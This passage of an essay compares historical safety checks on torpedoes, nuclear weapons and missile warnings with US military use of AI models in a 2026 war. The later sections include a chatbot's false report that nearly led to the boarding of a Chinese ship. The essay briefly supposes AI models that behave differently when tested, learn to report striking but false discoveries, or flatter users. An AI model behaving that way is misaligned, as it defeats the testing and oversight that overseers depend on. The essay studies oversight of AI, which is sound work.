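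The Germans punished people quickly, but they did not repair the torpedoes much faster than the Americans did. Wehr had withheld the bad results of 215 test shots through nets in September 1939, because he thought reporting a problem without a solution would harm morale. In May 1940 an expert told Dönitz that the depth problem was solved, when it had only become less severe. The crew of *U-94* found the cause when they examined their torpedoes at sea on January 30, 1942. Air pressure inside the submerged boat had leaked into the chamber containing the depth mechanism. Inspectors then found the same fault in half the torpedoes on submarines in port. The crew's discovery came 21 months after Raeder had appointed his commission, and the Americans took the same time to correct all their faults.

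Dönitz suspected his cipher at least as much as his torpedoes. He made more progress investigating the torpedoes because his captains could see one fail, and engineers could fire one at a target and measure what it did.

### A torpedo cannot recognise a test

The tests with the net, the cliff and the steel plates were reliable because a torpedo behaves the same way in a test as in battle if the physical conditions match. Newport's tests had missed the faults because their conditions did not match those of battle, much as the coin game's training levels had hidden the agent's real goal. Better tests were therefore enough to find the faults. Afterwards the Bureau's chief, Admiral William Blandy, ordered that no torpedo device become standard until it had passed tests resembling combat as closely as possible.

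Blandy's rule would catch fewer faults in an AI model that can tell a test from real use. If the Mark 14 had run at its set depth whenever a net was ahead of it, Lockwood's experiment would have cleared the torpedo and given the Bureau good reason to blame the captains. The navy would then have had to rely on combat records kept by a command that counted nine failures in 1,800 shots.

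## Cold War checks on nuclear weapons and missile warnings

The US Navy learned what was wrong with its torpedoes by firing them at enemy ships. Nobody could learn about nuclear weapons that way, so people trying to prevent an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion had to anticipate the danger. During the Cold War, American officials fitted locks to their own weapons, and officers on both sides disbelieved attack warnings from their own systems. This is the strongest historical evidence that rivalry can also make a country suspicious of its own instruments.

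### The inspection of 1960

In November and December 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected NATO bases in Europe where the United States kept nuclear weapons for its allies to use in a war. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who went with them, later recalled seeing allied fighter-bombers on a runway, loaded with American nuclear bombs, ready to fly, and guarded by a lone young American sentry with a rifle. American law required the United States to keep custody of the weapons until hostilities began, but the sentry could hardly have stopped an allied crew determined to take off. The committee came to regard this custody as fictional.

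Its members recommended electronic devices to improve control over the weapons. President Kennedy read their report soon after taking office and stopped distributing weapons to the allies while officials studied the problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List* includes an April 1961 instruction on securing the weapons in NATO Europe "against unauthorized use". Sandia, another weapons laboratory, began urgent work on a coded lock.

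A permissive action link is a switch inside a nuclear weapon that interrupts the electrical path needed to arm the warhead. A crew can load, fly and drop the weapon, but the warhead will not arm without the right code. The people guarding the weapon do not know the code, and their superiors send it only after someone with the authority to order the weapon's use has done so.

Even a short code gives some protection. Four digits allow 10,000 combinations, so a thief trying one every ten seconds might need almost 28 hours. Later versions of the lock disabled themselves after several wrong attempts. A thief limited to five attempts at a four-digit code would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of guessing it.

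On June 6, 1962, Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon that NATO commands already held or would receive, whether American or foreign forces were to use it. A week earlier, *Secret Memorandum from Jerome Bert Wiesner, Science Adviser to President Kennedy* (1962) had set out several options, with dates and costs. The following March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave work on the locks the highest national priority.

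### Whom the locks were meant to stop

American officials worried most about their allies. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, a task force under General Partridge reviewed how NATO controlled its nuclear weapons. According to a summary on OpEdNews, the task force found the safeguards adequate for weapons under American control but wanted more done to prevent anyone from seizing those assigned to other countries' forces. Kennedy's order also covered American units, which addressed the risk that an American officer might act without orders.

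The locks were therefore inward vigilance, but directed mainly at people, and at foreigners before Americans. In this respect they resemble the rules against human insiders more than a search for misalignment, since bombs have no goals of their own.

Officials feared that a bomb might explode by accident. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground. One of them went through most of the steps that would have armed it, and a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. The Pentagon eventually listed 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion.

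A code lock is a poor defence against such accidents, because a crash can crush the wiring and send current along unintended paths. Engineers added other protections, such as switches that close only under the conditions of a real flight and explosives that are hard to set off by fire or impact. In November 1963, Kennedy approved procedures for writing safety rules for nuclear weapons and asked for a summary of those rules and the lock procedures (Kennedy, 1963). So his government was guarding against both misuse by people and faults in the weapons, neither of which an enemy had caused.

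### Always and never

Commanders reasonably objected to the locks because they wanted weapons that would always work when the president ordered their use. Kennedy's advisers worried more about a weapon going off without his order. Specialists call the tension between these goals the always/never dilemma. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could make a weapon both safer and readier, and they put readiness first. The locks' developers had originally called them "prescribed action links" and changed "prescribed" to "permissive" partly because it sounded less restrictive to the military.

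The Soviet threat strengthened the commanders' case. Officials feared that NATO's headquarters and communications in Europe were so exposed that an attack could destroy the nuclear weapons before anyone authorised their use. Even weapons that survived would be useless if they were locked and the code didn't arrive. The congressional committee that had first recommended the locks also warned against fitting them to every kind of weapon before the armed forces had tried them in service.

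Officials took longer to decide on locks for missiles based in the United States. In August 1963 they put off a decision on locks for the Minuteman missile until they had a feasibility report, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, later said that the missiles did receive locks. But he said the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, set the codes to eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denies that anyone ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman.

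If Blair is right, a command that disliked a check installed it as ordered and then made it useless. Something similar could easily happen with AI if a ministry required an officer to approve each of a model's recommendations and the officer got into the habit of approving them all within seconds. But Blair's account is disputed, and it concerns one command, so it doesn't show that the locks in Europe were a sham.

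The locks on nuclear weapons had a great advantage over an investigation because nobody had to know why an officer was acting without authority in order to stop him. He might be a traitor, drunk or mistaken about his orders. Pistillo and colleagues want restrictions on AI models for the same reason. But a lock gives no protection when the person who holds the code believes a false report.

### A test attack on the live screens

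The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command, was responsible for warning both countries of a missile attack. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the authors' fellow senators, explained that the main check on a warning was the use of two kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch, and radars on the ground track the missile some minutes later. Some natural events look like a rocket engine to a satellite, and space debris can look like a missile to a radar, but the same thing is unlikely to deceive both.

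Suppose each kind of sensor falsely reports a mass attack on one day in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both will do so on the same day only about once in a million days, or 2,700 years. But if both sets of data reach the commander through one computer, and that computer falsely shows an attack on one day in 1,000, the second sensor adds almost no protection against false alarms. Its data must reach him by a separate route to serve as an independent check.

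On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Test data simulating an attack had entered the live display. The computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's staff couldn't immediately tell that it was false. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command American forces in a nuclear war, without him on board.

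*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwards the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who received some data directly from the sensors, noticed within a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none of the missiles on the screen. Senior officers took less than six minutes to decide that the warning was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation says that eight minutes passed before NORAD was confident of this.

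The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the early scepticism to low tension between the superpowers, although other accounts describe relations as already strained. People at the time and since have often blamed the false alarm on a technician loading a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) considers this a distortion, because NORAD had been testing software on the computers and could not explain how the simulated attack reached the live screens. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

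NORAD corrected the problem without knowing the exact cause. It required staff to warn everyone concerned before connecting the test computer to the main system, and it built a separate $16 million site for testing software. A ministry whose planning model has begun to behave strangely could also limit the damage before it finds the cause.

### A 46-cent chip

On May 28, 1980, a display at SAC falsely showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds. At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, it showed two missiles launched from submarines, and soon afterwards 200. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. They still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, because bombers caught on the ground would be lost. Twelve minutes after the first warning that morning, the Pentagon's screens also began to show 200 missiles, and then another 220 that had supposedly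 already landed.

Hart and Goldwater found that officers at every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing quite different numbers. But the alert procedures continued after officers had reached that conclusion. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, and SAC did not end its alert until 33 minutes after the first warning.

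The cause was a faulty chip worth 46 cents. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by a different route, so its staff could not see the false numbers they were sending to everybody else.

After June 3, NORAD added a program to catch any repeat of the error and ran the same equipment again to try to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred on June 6, the new program did not catch it in time, and SAC's crews started their engines again. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation very serious. He also didn't want repeated false alarms to make anyone ignore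 a real one.

NORAD changed its test messages so that they no longer looked like warnings, and gave its staff a display of the messages they were sending. In most circumstances, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with data straight from the sensors before alerting the bombers. The investigators had looked for a broken part, and did not need to suspect Soviet sabotage to do so. This is clear evidence against the claim that a country in a rivalry looks only for faults its enemy has caused.

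### Why the operators doubted the machine

Operators of missile warning systems had plenty of practice in doubting them. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences about signals that might have meant a threat to North America, and none turned out to be an attack. They held another 3,703 about routine matters. People who have received good advice from an AI model several thousand times may be slower than those operators to doubt the system when it goes wrong.

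This familiarity also had a drawback. In a November 1979 memorandum released by the State Department (1979), the adviser Marshal Shulman wrote that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. The political scientist Scott Sagan later argued that the results could have been much worse had an alarm coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. He thought officials preferred blaming a chip or a careless technician to admitting that they had designed parts of the system badly.

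The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, made a similar complaint in a private letter to Carter after newspapers reported the first alarm, which he called "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Pentagon drafted a reply that called his message inaccurate and unacceptable, and hard-liners in the administration got that wording approved. Yet Brown was already having the fault investigated, and in June 1980 he told Carter that they should be brutally honest in private while making the repairs with as little publicity as possible. American officials found it much easier to admit the faults to each other than to the Soviets, even though Brezhnev was right to worry.

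Stanislav Petrov had less information than the Americans and worked at a far more dangerous time. In the autumn of 1983 the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe, and a Soviet fighter had recently shot down a South Korean airliner. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes Petrov as the officer in command of an early-warning bunker south of Moscow shortly after midnight on September 26. Satellites reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more.

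Petrov judged the report false. According to Physics Today, this was mainly because he expected an American attack to involve a great many missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new. Soviet ground radars could not see beyond the horizon, so they could not confirm or rule out an attack until minutes later, when they detected no missiles. doc.surf's *1983 Soviet nuclear false alarm incident* attributes the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an unusual angle to the satellites. Engineers later added a cross-check with a satellite in a different orbit.

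Petrov's decision shows that people can overcome automation bias even when they have strong reason to fear an attack. But it was only one officer's decision, and a colleague on the same shift might have reported an attack. Petrov also judged his own machine by his belief about how the enemy would attack. That belief would have given him no reason to doubt NORAD's screens in November 1979, which showed the kind of attack he expected.

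The false data of June 1980 were so disorderly that operators could tell they were false partly by their appearance. The simulated attack of 1979 was written to look realistic, and staff recognised it as false by checking the sensors. A language model's recommendations will usually look realistic too. Staff who wanted to check a model's report of an enemy build-up would therefore need evidence that had not passed through the model, such as the original photographs.

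### RYAN

In the same years the Soviet Union ran a much larger warning system, which its leaders trusted too much. At a conference in May 1981, Brezhnev and Yuri Andropov, who headed the Soviet security and intelligence service (KGB), said that the United States was actively preparing for nuclear war. The KGB had created a programme called RYAN, after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", to watch for signs of such preparations. In a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Andropov told his officers that their main objective was not to miss them.

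*Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, uses files from the Stasi, the East German security service, to describe how the programme worked. In February 1983 the KGB's London office received a list of 20 tasks, which included finding out how much blood the blood banks held and watching the leaders of churches and banks. By 1986 the full list had grown to 292 signs, some of which concerned the White House parking lot. The KGB created 300 posts to handle the reports.

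The programme had a serious flaw, according to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. Officers abroad had to report alarming signs even if they did not believe them, and these reports alarmed headquarters, which demanded more. Reports that officers would send whether or not an attack was coming are no evidence of one, however many arrive.

A long list of signs also produces alarms by chance. If each of the 292 signs appears in 5% of ordinary weeks for reasons unrelated to war, about 15 of them will be present in a typical peaceful week. Someone in Moscow who didn't know this would see about 15 separate indications of an attack every week, when only a number well above 15 would be reason to worry. The KGB would have needed years of records from quiet times to learn how many signs were normal, but it was building the list during a crisis.

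The KGB also ran a computer model, which American officials called VRYAN, to compare the strength of the two sides. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), the model was meant to warn Soviet leaders when their country had become so weak by comparison that a pre-emptive attack might be justified. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the board as saying that the Soviets were "highly dependent" on the model, which weighed more than 40,000 items of data. Radar could show within minutes that the satellite warning Petrov received was false, but no sensor could show that VRYAN had misjudged the balance of power.

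In November 1983 NATO officers practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Gordievsky says that Moscow sent urgent telegrams to its offices in Western Europe about a nonexistent alert at American bases. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. The American officers in charge of the exercise noticed unusual Soviet activity and did nothing in response. The board thought this was the right decision, though the officers had made it by instinct.

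Historians disagree about how close this came to war. Fischer (1997), a CIA historian, concluded that Soviet fears were probably genuine and not merely propaganda. Nate Jones, who has written about the Stasi files, considers the full list of signs more sensible than the famous extracts suggest, and points out that the KGB had found the aircraft from which an American president would direct a nuclear war. RYAN may also have done some good, if the anxiety it caused helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev to disarm.

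People inside the programme came to doubt it. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, told his East German counterpart, Markus Wolf, that the list of warning signs needed revising and that they must not be deceived by it. Wolf noted that they had to keep asking whether a development really was a crisis. But this was more than three years after the programme began and nine months after the most dangerous moment. The KGB kept the programme running until 1989.

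RYAN fits the claim about outward vigilance much better than the false alarms do. It had elements of the spiral model, since the KGB read an exercise as a possible attack, and the Soviet response could have frightened NATO in turn. But Petrov served the same government in the same autumn, amid the same fear of an American attack, so neither the Soviet political system nor the level of tension can explain why he doubted his instrument while the KGB kept relying on RYAN. Unlike the KGB's officers abroad, he had a specific report that would soon prove true or false, and he was free to say that he didn't believe it.

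American intelligence analysts made a different mistake in two 1984 estimates. They said they strongly believed that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of war, and they dismissed Soviet statements to the contrary as propaganda. The advisory board criticised them for explaining away evidence that didn't fit. It wanted them to estimate both how likely each explanation was and how much harm wrongly rejecting it would do. As in the spiral game, even a modest probability can justify action when ignoring a real danger would do great harm.

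### What made the checks possible

The locks and the second sensor guarded against dangers everyone could imagine. A pilot might steal a bomber, or a computer might report an attack that wasn't happening. Either could destroy cities within an hour, and an investigation would quickly show whose weapon or warning system had caused it. No official wanted to be responsible for that, so the burden of a check seemed small.

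The government was much slower to deal with more routine problems in the same system. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had been saying since 1978 that NORAD's computers were inadequate and their power supply unreliable. According to the GAO, the Air Force took no effective action and accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the simulated attack appeared on its screens. The GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) attributed the problems to divided management and an order to use standard military computers that did not suit the job. The GAO testified in 1985 that the false warnings were continuing.

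The checks also had to be in place beforehand, because nobody could have built a radar or worked out a new procedure in the six minutes available in November 1979. The United States had combined satellites with radar for years because it knew that each could be wrong, and it had sent some of the data directly to several command posts. A ministry that waits until a war to look for a way to check its AI model will probably find that the model already processes every source it might use.

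As a further safeguard, Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the people who decide whether an attack is under way separate from those who would respond to it, because each group would be under great pressure and would have different things to consider. The German navy had done the reverse with Enigma when it put one office in charge of both the cipher and the inquiries into its security.

Some military AI systems would meet the conditions that produced these checks. One that could launch a nuclear missile would frighten people for the same reasons as an unguarded bomber, and officials would probably demand a lock. They would have less reason to demand one for a planning model that made a thousand recommendations, each slightly worse than it should have been. No single recommendation would cause a disaster, and officials could blame a lost battle on many other things.

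## American military AI in the 2026 war with Iran

In the spring of 2026 the United States used AI models to sort intelligence and propose targets in its war with Iran. The war offers some of the best evidence so far of how a large military treats such models in combat. Much of that evidence comes from anonymous officials who spoke to journalists, so some details remain uncertain.

### A thousand targets in a day

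*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's Claude to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff worked with Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources. The Americans attacked at more than twice the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Over the 38 days of the campaign, called Operation Epic Fury, they carried out 13,000 strikes, or about 340 a day.

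How much of the work the AI did is less clear. Air Force Times, citing the Washington Post, credits the software with producing hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day, which helped the Americans hit more than 1,000 targets. Futurism's *Moral Hazard* repeats a Wall Street Journal figure of more than 3,000 targets attacked using intelligence that Claude had gathered. "Generating" a target could mean detecting a building in an image, working out its coordinates, or moving it up a list that people drew up before the war.

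People still decided what to strike, and they were supposed to verify each target independently. If 20 teams had divided the first day's 1,000 targets among them and worked around the clock, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. Kane and Chaudhry cite a claim that Maven has since raised the pace to 5,000 targets in a single day, which would leave the same teams less than six minutes per target. Planners had probably studied many of the targets before the war, so they may have received more scrutiny than this suggests.

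American forces struck a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had worked out the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency information that did not show the school. According to The Decoder, the military missed a note identifying the building as a school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Air Force Times reported that people pressing for answers still did not know whether a human had checked the target.

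Bad data can cause such a strike without any misalignment, and could have done so without AI. The AI may have contributed by adding targets faster than the military could find people to check them.

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, recounts that Anthropic caught someone linked to Iran using Claude to track American warships from public information and to research weaknesses in ships' communications equipment. The "enemy's AI" and "our AI" can therefore be the same model. If Claude had learned a wrong goal in training, both sides might have been relying on a misaligned model.

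### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

Before the war began, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had decided to put speed first. In its AI Acceleration Strategy (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior leaders on January 9 that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth did not define the term. An AI researcher would take it to mean misalignment, but elsewhere in the memo he uses "aligned" for policies that follow the president's plans, so he may have meant only that different parts of the Pentagon would be poorly coordinated.

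His orders are clearer. He wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. He created a Barrier Removal Board that could waive any requirement not set by law, including, according to Kane and Chaudhry, requirements for testing. Officials had to report every month on how quickly they were deploying AI, and to measure how much people used it and how it affected their missions, but none of these measures directly counts a model's mistakes.

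Hegseth also told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He gave this wartime footing as a reason to remove checks, which is unusually direct support for the claim that rivalry makes a country less careful about its own AI. But he accepted that something might be wrong with the models and judged the risk worth taking, whereas the German navy's investigators had cleared Enigma because they thought nobody could break it. An official can demand strong evidence before stopping a model and still recognize that it may have faults.

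He had some reasons for this choice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that when more than 1,300 AI workers called for slower development, people inside and outside the administration answered, "What about China?" They feared losing a lead they put at about six months. A military that uses old models may also make more errors, since newer ones tend to invent fewer answers. And AI proved useful in combat. Seck's (2026) *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* attributes the claim in its title to Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who commands the Air Force's special operations forces.

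Hegseth's strategy also called for constant experiments in the field, with feedback in days rather than years. As with the American torpedoes, these experiments could reveal some faults sooner than a slow approval process would. But they would reveal only faults that users can see, and a planning model that gave slightly bad advice would probably still score well on number of users.

The strategy did include one check on how the military's own models behave. Hegseth ordered his AI office to create tests of "model objectivity" within 90 days, because he objected to models whose developers had tuned them towards an ideology. He also wanted models free of company rules that might limit lawful military uses. The Pentagon was therefore willing to suspect that a model had values its users did not want. But it was looking for political bias introduced by suppliers, and a model could pass such a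 test while pursuing a goal that neither its supplier nor the Pentagon had chosen.

### Assurance without an office

On June 5 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which made "assurance" one of its four pillars. Kane and Chaudhry explain that this meant making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A steerable and controllable model is close to the opposite of a misaligned one, so official policy now addressed misalignment. But the memorandum did not assign the work to an office or direct any money to it, and it repeated the demand to deploy new models within about a month.

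Kane and Chaudhry support rapid adoption, and they think poor testing will slow it down. Each of the Pentagon's older AI systems did one task and didn't change, so engineers could test it once. Models like Claude do many tasks, and developers replace them every few months. Kane and Chaudhry argue that if nobody has found out how a new model fails, its users will learn not to trust it and will work around it.

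That prediction is the opposite of the fear that officers will trust AI too much. Both could be true of the same headquarters if officers who had seen a model fail avoided it while their colleagues kept accepting its answers. The Pentagon would then hear little about the failures, as happened when submarine captains worked around the magnetic exploder.

The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI was also understaffed. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports the GAO's finding that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. In his strategy, Hegseth planned to give AI models to three million military and civilian personnel. Other parts of the military also test AI, so the office was not the only safeguard against faulty models.

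The Pentagon had given this office the job in 2022. If it still had so few staff in February, the months of fighting that followed did not cause the shortage. This fits the weaker version of the claim, since the neglect came before the fighting. Hegseth's call to act as if at war fits the stronger version better, but it came from rivalry and preparation for war, so the two causes are hard to separate.

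During the war, the Pentagon added AI models faster than it added the means to check them. On May 1, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, it allowed eight companies' leading models to run on its most secret networks, up from one. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) had reported in March that the Pentagon was turning to OpenAI. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon did not add testing facilities, staff or lawyers to match.

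More suppliers could help, since an analyst could ask two models the same question and investigate when they disagreed. But this would not catch an error both models made, and someone would need time to investigate the disagreements.

### The report on the Chinese ship

On September 18, CNN reported that an AI error had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship during the war. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) relied on four unnamed sources. Most other news outlets repeated CNN's story, so their coverage adds little evidence.

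The error began when an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

The analyst did not notice the error and used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. The report circulated within the military, and commanders began preparing an interception. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. One of them and a third source said military aircraft were already in the air.

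Just before the planned operation, "officials dug deeper" into the analyst's report, according to a CNN passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that the analyst had used AI to help produce the report and that the chatbot had misidentified the ship's cargo. They stopped the operation before anyone boarded. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

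According to CNN, a special operations analyst wrote the faulty report and other people found the fault. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* wrongly credits the analyst with discovering it. The difference matters to the case for an independent check, because an analyst who had already accepted the chatbot's answer was badly placed to catch the error. CNN also described a plan to intercept and board the ship, whereas Campbell (2026), in *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, wrote that the United States had "nearly attacked" it.

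CNN's passage about the discovery doesn't explain what prompted the closer look. Neither do the detailed retellings by Schuler and in The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Officers may always re-examine the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, in which case the procedure worked, though very late. But if the error was caught only because one of them happened to have a doubt, a similar report might get through on another day. The Maritime Executive, citing CNN's sources, says comparable errors had happened before.

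The military has not supplied the missing details. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's requests for comment. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

One of CNN's sources said the false report "almost started a war", which may be too strong. A blog post by Brittiney V (2026), *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that American special forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean in late 2025, seized Chinese-made parts that officials believed were meant for Iran's missile programme, and let the ship continue. That did not lead to a war with China, but boarding a Chinese ship in the middle of another war could have been much more dangerous, especially if the Chinese crew had resisted or the Americans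 had found nothing.

The earlier seizure also makes the commanders' reaction easier to understand. Chinese goods for Iranian weapons were a real concern, so a report of nuclear components on a Chinese ship would have looked like a more serious case of a problem they already knew about.

### Who trusted the chatbot

The episode fits the claim about wartime vigilance because the military acted quickly on weak evidence against a rival, and no one suspected the tool that produced the evidence until the last moment. But only the analyst is known to have trusted the chatbot. The officers who sent up aircraft trusted a colleague and a report in the usual format, and they apparently did not know that AI had written it.

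This makes the second use of AI as important as the first. An officer who saw a chatbot's answer on a screen might have asked where it came from. Once the analyst had put the answer into the standard format, it looked like the work of a person who had weighed the sources. A reader might also have thought that two independent sources, public records and intercepted signals, both pointed to nuclear components, when a single chatbot had interpreted them both.

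Research on chatbots suggests some reasons why the analyst might have accepted the answer. Defense One (2026) describes a study from the Wharton business school, which found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results. Users sometimes rely on an answer even when they know it is wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that chatbots that flatter users give them false confidence and reinforce what they already believe.

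The second finding suggests how suspicion of an enemy and trust in a tool could strengthen each other. An analyst who already suspects a ship may ask leading questions, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its users may confirm the suspicion in what reads like an independent assessment. This is only one possible explanation, because it is not known what this analyst expected to find or how the question was worded.

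A human analyst could have made the same mistake without AI, and a false report from a trusted analyst might have sent aircraft towards the Chinese ship just as fast. People who expect an attack can quickly misidentify something harmless. In December 2024 the crew of the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy fighter after mistaking it for a missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group then attacking American ships. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes a chain of problems behind the error and mentions no chatbot.

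AI can still make such errors more common by letting analysts ask many more questions. Suppose one ship in 1,000 is carrying nuclear components, and a chatbot always flags that ship but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. If analysts ask about all 1,000 ships, it will flag about 11, ten of them wrongly. A commander who receives one of those 11 reports and hears nothing about the other 989 ships will think the evidence is much stronger than it is. A person with the same error rate but time to examine only 50 ships would probably flag at most one wrongly.

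The 1% is too low by some measures. Kane and Chaudhry cite the HalluLens benchmark, on which leading models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from 2025, and newer models probably do better. Nobody has said publicly which model the analyst used.

If Brittiney V quotes CNN's article accurately, one of its sources made a similar point about speed, saying that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster".

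### A mistake or a wrong goal

The chatbot seems to have made an ordinary mistake, known as a hallucination. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that it was misaligned, and no enemy had to tamper with it to cause the error. The episode is therefore direct evidence about trust in a faulty tool, but only indirect evidence about what would happen if the tool had a wrong goal.

It would be hard to tell from one answer whether the model had made a simple mistake or had learned to report striking discoveries. If analysts had rated striking discoveries above dull ones during training, the model might learn to produce them, and its report on the ship could look exactly like this one. An investigator would need hundreds of its answers, along with evidence of what each ship was really carrying. Simple mistakes might well include both false alarms and dangerous ships passed as harmless, while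 a model that had learned to produce discoveries would mostly raise false alarms.

Even that test could mislead, because militaries investigate alarms much more than reports of no threat. Officials looked closely at this report because they were about to board the ship. If the chatbot had declared a dangerous cargo harmless, no aircraft would have taken off and probably nobody would have checked. The known errors would then all be false alarms, whatever mix of errors the chatbot actually made. To correct for this, investigators would need to check a random sample of the ships it had cleared.

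The episode is evidence against the bleakest view of wartime trust. Officials questioned a dramatic report about a rival's ship while forces were preparing to act on it, and they traced the mistake to their own side's tool. But aircraft took off before anyone had established whether the threat was real, as in the Cold War false alarms. The mistake was also easier to catch because a ship's cargo can be verified. Officials would have found it harder to judge a model's recommendation about which of two ports to blockade.

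### After the disclosure

The Pentagon had heard public warnings before CNN's story. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a September 16 hearing in Washington argued that AI could choose targets faster than people could authenticate them. CNN found that different commands used different AI tools under different safety rules, with no common standard for verifying the tools' output. The Pentagon's principles call for traceable, reliable and governable AI, but an analyst could follow a local interpretation of them and still send out the report on the ship.

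IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then wrote to Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to ask for investigations. They wanted inspectors general, who investigate misconduct and waste within government departments, to have unrestricted access to evidence about the ship and the Minab school strike. The senators were concerned that agencies had put speed first. Inspectors general are not responsible for how quickly the military adopts AI, so they would be closer to an independent check than the offices that deploy it. But the senators belonged to the minority party, and their letter could not compel anyone to act.

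The near-boarding happened in the spring, before President Trump signed the June memorandum on assurance. The memorandum did not name an office responsible for assurance or relax the deadline for new models. It is unclear whether the people who drafted it knew about the incident.

The most visible change came in November, when the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the "Super Intelligence Office". According to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), the office's mission and existing programmes stayed the same. One inexpensive remedy would be to make analysts mark any finding from a chatbot and attach the original evidence, so the next officer could check it. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced such a rule.

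## The Pentagon's suspicion of an American AI company

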